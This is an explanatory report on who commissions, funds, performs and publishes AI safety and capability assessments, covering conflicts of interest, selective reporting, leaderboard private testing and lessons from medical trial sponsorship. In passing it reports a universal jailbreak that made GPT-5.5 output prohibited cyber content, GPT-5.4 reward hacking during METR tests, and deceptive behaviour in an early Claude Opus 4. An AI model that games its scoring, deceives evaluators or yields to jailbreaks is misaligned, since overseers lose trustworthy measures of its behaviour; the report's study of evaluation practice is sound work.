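# Disclosure of who commissions and who performs AI safety and capability assessments

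## Who commissions, pays for and performs an AI assessment

An AI assessment is a test or review of what an AI model can do, how dangerous it is, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run assessments before releasing a model and summarise them in a report called a system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were done in-house.

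Outside bodies do the rest, usually on terms that the developer strongly influences. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, attribute this influence to developers' control of the models, logs and data that any serious test needs. Whoever controls these largely decides what to test, who tests it, who pays, what to publish and how to interpret the result. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell which of these decisions the developer made. A disclosure duty would require developers to say who commissioned, paid for and performed each assessment.

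### What the assessments measure

A capability assessment measures what a model can do when the tester seriously tries to get its best performance. The research organisation METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Other capability tests cover skills that matter mainly because of the damage they could do, such as virology or breaking into computer networks.

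A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model (filters, monitors, blocking systems) withstand attempts to get past them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran on GPT-5.5. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats the safeguards across many prompts. It got the model to produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious query in the test set.

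A risk assessment uses both kinds of evidence to judge how likely serious misuse or an accident is, and how bad it would be, given what the model can do, what protections surround it and who will have access. No single test is enough to judge this. OpenAI's glossary accordingly uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also rest on documents and interviews. Outsiders have been less involved in this broader judgement than in the tests. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have given evaluators no access to a developer's live internal systems, so they can hardly judge whether its internal safeguards are sufficient.

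*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sets out the three kinds of assessment as a sequence. The developer's internal team first checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold tied to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A system card can therefore justify a release by reporting either that the model fell short of the threshold or that it crossed the threshold but the safeguards worked well enough. The accuracy of the capability test matters because a result that wrongly puts the model below the threshold also removes the main reason to examine the safeguards.

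The evidence in a system card can be quite informal. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the panel scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert, and that both system cards reported the exercise.

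### Six roles behind one phrase

An AI assessment involves six jobs, which different parties can hold: commissioning it (deciding that it will happen, and on what terms), paying for it, designing the test, performing it, interpreting the result, and deciding what to publish. People tend to call an evaluation independent if someone outside the developer did any of these jobs. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish between developing, conducting and interpreting evaluations. They add that the boundaries blur in practice, since interpreting a result accurately may require close knowledge of how the test was built.

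Whoever commissions an assessment decides whether it happens at all, and even a perfectly honest evaluator has no influence if nobody asks for a test. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for outside evaluation if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as credit towards the cost of using its models, and that some decline it. It also says that no payment depends on the findings. That condition rules out paying for favourable findings, but Thurnherr and colleagues worry that an evaluator who depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to keep them satisfied.

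Two parties can share the design of a single test. In the GPT-5.5 exercise, UK AISI devised the attack and built the software to carry it out, while OpenAI supplied the malicious queries. The test was not lenient, since the institute broke the safeguards, but a reader would want to know that the finding covers queries the developer chose.

Judgements about which results count can change an estimate substantially after testing has finished. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the raw success rate implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring without doing the intended work. Not counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

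Contracts can give the developer control over whether an assessment is published. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI require an assessor to submit its work for review and get written approval before publishing. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after going through it. Readers cannot tell from the published reports whether the approval requirement has ever stopped or softened a report.

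Common arrangements fill the six roles in different ways. Individual contracts vary, and these are typical patterns:

| Arrangement | Commissions | Pays | Designs | Performs | Interprets | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | Contractor, developer or both | Contractor | Contractor, then developer | Developer, through a right of approval |
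| Unpaid non-profit that needs access to unreleased models | Developer, by granting access | Non-profit's donors | Non-profit | Non-profit | Non-profit, then developer | Non-profit, if the developer approves |
| Government institute testing by agreement | Institute and developer together | Government | Institute, sometimes with the developer's material | Institute | Institute, then developer | Depends on the agreement |
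| Benchmark builder with developer funding | Builder or funder for the benchmark; developer for a run on its own model | Developer | Builder | Often the developer | Often the developer | Builder for the benchmark; developer for its own scores |

When a developer's own team performs the assessment, companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and a co-author of Kalkar's paper, said at a 2024 workshop (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The developer's judgment also matters when an outside evaluator performs the assessment, because after the evaluator draws its conclusion, the developer draws its own when it writes the system card and decides whether to release.

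The label "third party" fills in only the table's column for who performs the test. It applies to the contractor, the non-profit and the government institute alike. The developer pays the contractor but not necessarily the other two, and the institute can have a say in the terms that a contractor lacks. The non-profit takes no fee but still depends on the developer for permission to access the model. If a developer's staff run a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) on their own model, the score is an internal assessment, even if outsiders wrote every question.

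Developers' own accounts lump these cases together. In the survey for *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned external testing before deployment. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes alongside private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, but did not distinguish public institutes that test under an agreement from suppliers on a contract. Readers need that distinction to assess conflicts of interest.

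Assessors may divide the roles unevenly even when no developer is among them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Kenyan staff are still listed as co-authors of the report, so co-authorship does not show who controlled the testing. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on method and interpretation and can report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. Evaluators must also be able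 to repeat the tests and continue the work over time. This is a demanding standard, and an evaluator's name and legal status are only weak evidence that the evaluator meets it.

### Two directions of distortion

A developer with a model ready to release has a reason to want reassuring results, which can bias its assessment towards understating danger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a structural conflict in which the company competes on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether its own model is too risky to release. They add that its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the scope of the work or sign off early.

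Sales and fundraising create the opposite incentive. Customers choose models, and investors value developers, partly based on what the models can do. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer higher capability scores and to feature the tests on which its model does best.

Some tests matter to both regulators and customers. A high score for breaking into computer systems worries a regulator but attracts a buyer of security software. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have used this to their advantage. A finding that a model can scheme or plan supports a company's claim to be close to very advanced AI, and the company can promote such findings through its system cards and its choice of whom to give access. Leicht adds that evaluators also have reasons to favour dramatic results, because these get attention in the press and on social media, and a headline works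 almost as well when the behaviour appears in 1% of trials as in 50%. If that is right, taking no money from the developer would not by itself make an evaluator neutral. However, Leicht argues from incentives and does not measure how often they change a finding.

Anthropic's handling of its model Mythos could be read as a candid warning or as exaggeration. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that the model was too dangerous for public release and gave a small group of organisations access for security testing. Cybersecurity experts agreed that its capabilities mattered, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. These events don't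 show that Anthropic exaggerated, since holding back a product costs revenue and two months is long enough to build better safeguards. Yet the April announcement was also very effective publicity, and anyone who assumes that developers always play down danger would have taken it as an admission against the company's own interest.

The result a developer would prefer is easier to guess for some assessments than for others. In safeguard tests, it is fairly clearly a pass, since hardly any developer gains from news that its protections fail. In capability tests, it depends on the audience and on where the threshold lies. A developer might prefer a result just below the threshold, high enough to impress but low enough to trigger no further duties. The Frontier Model Forum identifies a narrow miss of a dangerous-capability threshold as a result that an outside party could usefully replicate.

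### The comparison with self-valuation

A self-valuation is an owner's statement of what its asset is worth, made by the owner or by someone the owner hired. A developer that commissions an assessment of its own AI model is in much the same position. It knows the model better than anyone else, gains or loses by the finding, and decides who else may examine the model. Hiring a professional may improve the work, but it doesn't remove the developer's interest in the result. The result the developer prefers also depends on the occasion, just as a homeowner hopes for a high valuation when applying for a loan and a low one when property tax is due.

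AI assessments resemble house valuations and company accounts less closely in how they are checked afterwards. If a house sells, the price shows how far off the estimate was. Auditors check company accounts, but that check is far from perfect. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous outside verification with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

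A customer who buys a model for its coding score will soon find out whether it can code. Claims about danger can't be tested as quickly, because a year without incidents is consistent with a harmless model, a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused, or good safeguards. Leicht expects sceptics to mistake an uneventful release for proof that the evaluators' warnings were wrong. Developers also keep updating their systems, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, so the version that the evaluators tested may be gone before anyone learns whether they were right.

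## How the commissioning party can shift a result

A commissioner can shift the result of an AI assessment in at least nine ways. It can make choices before testing starts, influence the evaluator through money, access or personal ties, or control what readers see afterwards. Few of these ways require lying, since a report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead if the commissioner passed over a stricter evaluator, dropped a harder test or withheld other results.

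| Mechanism | Does it need dishonesty? | What disclosure would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | No. A developer may sincerely prefer a lenient evaluator's methods | Every evaluator the developer approached, and what each one found |
| Choice of test and threshold | No | Who chose the test and the pass mark, when they did so, and which tests they dropped |
| Limits on time and access | No. The limits often have practical causes | Days of testing, the model version, and the tools and information the developer withheld |
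| Contingent fee | No, although it rewards dishonesty | The payment terms, including any payment that depends on release |
| Hope of repeat work | No. The evaluator may not notice the bias | The share of the evaluator's income that comes from the developer, with past and pending contracts |
| Dependence on continued model access | No | Who grants access, on what terms, and who can end it |
| Equity and personal ties | No | Shareholdings, previous jobs and job offers of the people who do the work |
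| Review or redaction before publication | Not for real secrets; yes if the developer uses secrecy as a pretext | Who could demand changes, and where they made cuts |
| Selective reporting | Not always. Each published result may be true | A complete list of assessments, including unfinished and unpublished ones |

### Choosing the evaluator, the test and the conditions

Evaluators differ in method and strictness, and a developer that knows their earlier work can often guess how each would judge its model. It can hire the one it expects to be most lenient. It can also hire several and show only the most favourable report, as bond issuers have done with credit-rating agencies.

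Suppose a developer commissions four evaluators to assess a dangerous model and publishes any clearance it gets. If each evaluator independently has a 0.3 probability of clearing the model, all four refuse with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. At least one therefore clears it with probability 0.76, even though every evaluator worked honestly and most of them would probably have objected.

A clearance obtained this way is also weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose each evaluator, judging independently, would clear a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. If the developer asked only one evaluator, a clearance is three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If it asked four and needed only one to agree, the ratio falls to about 1.3, because a safe model almost always gets at least one clearance and a dangerous one does 76% of the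 time. A reader who began at even odds should be 75% confident that the model is safe in the first case and 57% in the second. Real evaluators share methods and tend to agree, which reduces the effect. If they always agreed, asking four would give the developer no advantage over asking one. Naming the evaluator who cleared the model doesn't solve the problem, because the reader also needs to know about the other three.

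The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of tester. A drug company can measure whether a heart medicine lowers cholesterol instead of whether it prevents deaths, and an AI developer can ask a model multiple-choice questions about viruses instead of checking whether it helps a novice in a laboratory. Both tests provide real evidence, but it is less direct than a reader might assume. The choice of pass mark can also shift the result. METR made two estimates of GPT-5.4's time horizon, one that counted successes from reward hacking and one that didn't, and a threshold of 10 hours would have fallen between them. A developer that sets the threshold and the counting rules before anyone sees a result can't fit them to the model afterwards, and a dated record would prove that it set them in advance.

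Limits on time and access mostly bias tests of safeguards and dangerous capabilities towards reassuring results. An evaluator who spends three days trying to break a filter may miss an attack that a criminal would find in three months. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers restrict evaluators' access to details of their models and demand very quick results, which makes it hard for outsiders to reach confident conclusions. Developers may have ordinary reasons for these limits, such as a release date or fear of leaks, but "we found no serious weakness" still means little to a reader who doesn't know how long the evaluator looked and what it could access.

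### Money, access and personal ties

A fee that depends on the result gives an evaluator the most direct reason to prefer one finding. A promise never to pay for findings, like OpenAI's, still allows a contract that pays the evaluator when the model launches. Such a contract creates much the same incentive as paying for a pass, because a bad finding could delay the launch and the payment. Disclosures of payment terms therefore have to include when payment is due as well as the amount.

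A flat fee removes an assessor's financial incentive to favor the client on the current job, but the assessor may still hope to be hired again. LMArena, for example, runs a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it also earned revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all have models on the leaderboard, among those it worked with. By June the paid service had reached annualized revenue of 100 million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the income depends on their continuing to buy. This gives LMArena a reason to keep developers content, though it doesn't show that any customer got a better ranking. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, was designed to remove this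 kind of incentive.

An unpaid evaluator can face the same pressure if it depends on the developer for access. A developer that grants access voluntarily can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. Even without a threat, an evaluator that hopes to test the next model may describe a weakness more gently or give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline case. A true statement that the evaluator was unpaid would then make it look more independent than it is.

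Individual staff can hold equity or have personal ties that a statement about the organisation may miss. An evaluation company may hold no shares in a developer, but the employee who scores the borderline answers may own some or have applied for a job there. The field is small and people move between developers, evaluators and government institutes, so ruling out everyone with a tie would exclude much of the expertise. Disclosure lets the evaluator decide who should step aside from a particular job and readers check that decision.

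### Review and selective reporting

A developer that reviews a report before publication can protect real secrets and correct mistakes, but it can also ask for softer wording or cut an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place inside their companies. Readers can't detect an unmarked cut, but if the evaluator marks each one, gives a general reason for it and says whether it agreed, readers at least know where to be careful.

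Selective reporting can distort a score even when every test is sound. Suppose a developer runs the same test five times on a model whose true score is 70 and publishes only the highest result. If the runs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five will be on average 1.163 standard deviations above the true score, so the published score will average about 72.3.

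Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. Under the same assumptions, the better of two runs is 1.1 points too high on average, the best of ten is 3.1 points too high, and the best of twenty 3.7. The gain shrinks if the runs share a source of error, such as the same badly worded questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of five is about 1.6 points too high.

A developer that wants to look safe would run a test of dangerous capabilities several times and publish the lowest score. Suppose the true score is 70 and the threshold for extra safeguards is 69. A single run falls below the threshold with probability 0.31, but the lowest of five runs falls below it with probability 0.84. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing the average of all its runs. If it publishes only one score, a reader who knows how many runs there were and how widely they varied can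 roughly correct for the selection.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market for AI evaluation with one-sided reporting. Each test of an AI system produces a noisy score, and the developer's published score changes only if the new score is higher, so published scores never fall. They assume developers behave this way, and a simulation cannot confirm that assumption.

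### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined selective reporting on LMArena's leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry method, a statistical technique also used to rank players in sports and online games. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

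Developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores in private and publish only the version they preferred. To learn how common this was, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, all entered before it released its Llama 4 models, along with 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images, and could not identify the makers of 14 more. The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

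The researchers also tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses that some of them had entered models there, so readers know they have an interest in the result.

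Arena rejected much of the criticism. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. It argued that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. It estimated that private testing raised a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank to zero as new votes arrived. It said that a much larger figure of 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

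Arena is right that the 100-point figure is unreliable. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, but testing more versions can't reduce the gain if nothing else changes. Arena's answer about the identical copies is weaker, because a developer who keeps the higher score still benefits from the noise, even though the overlapping margins of error mean that nobody should think one copy better than the other.

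The two sides are closer on the size of that benefit than their exchange suggests. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical copies would then score about 14 points too high on average, not far from Arena's 11. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 because they use an approximation that overstates the expected maximum.

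Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena more about versions that really differ in quality. If the true scores of 50 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, the version with the highest measured score would come out about 47 points above the average version. About 4 of those points would be luck, and the other 43 would reflect a real ability to win votes. Arena regards selecting the best version this way as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that a developer with many attempts can overtake a rival whose models are better on the whole but who enters only one. They also argue that developers end up choosing models for their appeal to Arena's voters, which isn't the same as general quality. The score may thus be nearly correct for the winning version but a poor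 guide to how good the developer's models are at anything else.

The Llama 4 release raised a different problem, because the public did not get the version that had earned the high score. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was an experimental model customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When Meta submitted the ordinary version, it performed significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Even if the votes were accurate, the ranking would mislead anyone who planned to use the released model. A plain statement of which version the voters had judged would have prevented the confusion.

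The site has since changed some of its rules. By September 2025, LMArena's policy (2025) was to mark a score as preliminary if it rested on votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes had come in. This removes most of the effect of luck, because the new votes don't depend on which version did well in private. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, added that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. It also requires a developer that previews a model on the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

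The most recent version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and set a fixed limit on the number of versions, but the policy includes neither measure. Safety assessments usually lack even the partial protection the leaderboard now has. If a developer picks the most reassuring of several private runs for its system card, there is no large group of new testers to correct the result after release.

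### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Researchers have measured the influence of commissioners far more thoroughly in medicine than on any AI leaderboard, and disclosure helped make that possible. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports declare their funders, so analysts can sort trials by funder and compare the results.

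The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that its product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

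The review found no clear difference for harmful side effects. The estimate was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93 and the evidence came from only four papers. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, overstated the finding when it said the review showed that company studies routinely report fewer harms.

Poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers unaware of who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). According to TranspariMED, Lundh and colleagues point to other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question and which favourable results it reports. An AI developer could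 likewise choose an easy question, have an evaluator run the test flawlessly, and then summarise the answer too generously. A reviewer who checked only the technical quality of the test would miss both problems.

Part of the association may arise because companies spend money on drugs they expect to succeed, so their trials might do better even if nobody influenced the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of the 303 trials funded solely by industry favoured the sponsor's product (92%), against 85 of the 106 funded partly by industry (80%). The companies' choice of drugs could also explain some of this difference. Trials of successful drugs are also likely to attract more citations, so both percentages are a poor guide to trials in general.

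Turner and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) by comparing regulatory records with journal articles for the same trials. Drug companies had to give the US Food and Drug Administration the results of the trials they ran to win approval, whether or not they were later published. Nearly all the trials that the regulator judged positive reached the journals. Most of the others either stayed unpublished or appeared in a form that made the outcome look positive. A doctor who relied on journals therefore saw a better record than the regulator did. The companies' skill at picking good drugs can't explain the gap, because the comparison uses the same drugs and trials throughout.

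### Trial registration

To help prevent selective publication, US law requires many clinical trials to be put on record before their results exist. For most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage, a 2007 act requires the responsible party to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry identifies the sponsor and the primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial will measure. The responsible party must normally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, but can get more time in some cases, such as when regulators have not yet approved the product. A sponsor can still abandon an unwelcome trial or switch to a more favorable outcome, but the original entry remains public.

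Sponsors have broken these rules by posting many results late and some not at all, and the regulator has seldom used its power to fine them. Journals now commonly require authors to state what part the sponsor played in designing, running and publishing a study, but they often fail to enforce this, according to TranspariMED's account of the Cochrane review. When nobody checks disclosures, readers may take silence to mean that there was nothing to declare.

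Some evidence fits the view that registration makes reporting more honest. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Null results, meaning no clear benefit or harm, were more common among the 25 later trials.

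Registration is a plausible cause. A researcher who has to name the primary outcome in advance can't search the data for a measure that turned out well and then present it as the aim of the trial. But a comparison of the years before and after 2000 also reflects everything else that changed. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new drugs less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first, or begun to compare new drugs with effective treatments more often than with placebos. Kaplan and Irvin recorded which trials had registered before publication, what each drug was compared with and whether a company shared the cost. These records help test some of the rival explanations, but they can't rule out the possibility that fewer good new treatments were left to find. To isolate the effect of registration, one would compare similar registered and unregistered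 trials from the same years, ideally with registration assigned at random.

The government helped to fund every trial in the study, before and after 2000, so a change in who paid is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If registration caused the decline, publicly funded researchers had also been choosing among outcomes in a way that favoured positive findings. A government institute that tests AI models could do the same without taking any money from a developer.

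### Applying the medical evidence to AI

The medical studies give reason to expect that developers influence the assessments they commission, but they don't show by how much. A drug company almost always wants its product to look effective, whereas an AI developer may want a high capability score for its customers and a low one for its regulator. If these pressures partly cancel out, the average bias across all AI assessments could be close to zero even if individual results were badly skewed in both directions. The ratio of 1.27 from the Cochrane review is therefore no basis for discounting an AI test score.

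Medicine has many trials that no manufacturer sponsored, so researchers can compare their results with those of sponsored trials. AI has few independent tests, because developers control access to unreleased models. When outsiders do test a model, they often use a later version or a different method, and either could by itself explain a difference in results.

To estimate sponsorship bias in AI assessments, researchers would need many cases in which a developer's evaluator and an independent one tested the same version of a model for the same property. They would need all the results from both, and they would need to know who commissioned and paid for each test. Comparing the average results of in-house and outside tests would not be enough, because developers might invite outsiders mainly when they feel confident about a model, or mainly when their own staff have found something worrying.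 Either habit would create a difference between the averages even without bias.

The method that Turner and colleagues used for antidepressants would be easier to apply. A regulator with a complete list of the assessments a developer had made of a model, and their results, could compare it with the system card to see whether unfavourable results had been left out. It wouldn't have to decide which assessments were correct or find an independent evaluator for each one.

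## What AI developers and evaluators disclose now

System cards are the main public record of who tests AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced each evaluation in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and identified that organisation's funders. It found that 68% of the evaluations were internal. The other 32%, about 166 evaluations, were done by outside organisations and average a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

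A small set of foundations, companies and governments funds these evaluators. Some overlap would occur by chance. If twenty evaluators each drew one of ten funders at random, the average funder would support two of them, but at least one would probably support four. Funding in the mapping was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since a foundation with a large budget will back more evaluators than a small one whatever its motives, and concentration doesn't show that funders influence findings. But two evaluators with different names may rely on the same donor, so a reader who treats their reports as independent may be giving them too much weight.

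The 68% figure also depends on what developers chose to cite. If the 75 cards had left out another 200 internal tests and 20 outside ones, the internal share would be about 75%. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing. The mapping could include only funding that evaluators or funders disclose, so its count of evaluators with developer money is a minimum, and an evaluator with no recorded developer payment may still have received one.

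### What readers learn from a system card

A system card may give an evaluation's result with few details of how the evaluator reached it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the non-profit evaluator Transluce, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, one developer declined to name its outside evaluators. Without an evaluator's name, outsiders cannot look up its other clients, its shareholders or its record of criticising developers.

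Readers also can't tell from a general statement about payment whether the evaluator in a particular card was paid. OpenAI, for example, offers to compensate its outside assessors, but some decline.

Developers sometimes publish findings that count against them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, had advised against deploying an early version of the model. Anthropic added that later training had largely dealt with the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for including the advice, although a bad finding harms a developer less when it concerns a version that has already been replaced.

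Evaluators can also publish criticism themselves. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration of AI research.

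This kind of disclosure is more useful than a sentence in a system card saying that an outsider reviewed the work, because METR set out the developer's case and then its own objections, and readers could compare the two. Many safety arguments rest on surveys, judgement and assumptions as well as test scores, and METR could not have made these objections by publishing only a score.

Even a detailed outside review may rest on material that the public can't see. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, unredacted sample data from tests for the Claude 4 system card, and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 fell short of one of its capability thresholds for autonomy. Near the start, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions on which the safety argument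 seemed likely to depend. METR could not publish the answers, but it told readers that the checklist existed and what it was for, so they know where they are relying on METR's word.

Even less is disclosed about ordinary benchmark scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects published results and checks what information accompanies them. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. One check looks for basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt wording, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. In matched reports from developers and outsiders, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

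Only one party had reported a model's result on a benchmark in 98.2% of cases. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. Two honest teams can get different scores by using different prompts or giving the model more time, so these differences aren't evidence of bias. But when neither team publishes its settings, an outsider can't tell whether the methods differed for honest reasons or were chosen to produce a favourable score.

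The data behind Evaluation Cards label the evaluator's relationship to the developer as first-party, third-party or collaborative. This helps readers separate internal results from the rest, but it doesn't show who paid for the evaluation.

### The FrontierMath case

The best-known case of late disclosure in AI evaluation is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper. Few people noticed until January 2025, when an online discussion drew attention to the funding and some mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

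Besides providing funding, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch later clarified that it was withholding the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could run its own check.

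None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But readers of the December announcement had no way to weigh two possible problems. A developer that funds a benchmark has a reason to care how hard it is and when it appears, and a developer that holds the solutions could inflate its score, either deliberately or by letting them leak into its training data. Disclosing the payment alone would have alerted readers only to the first problem.

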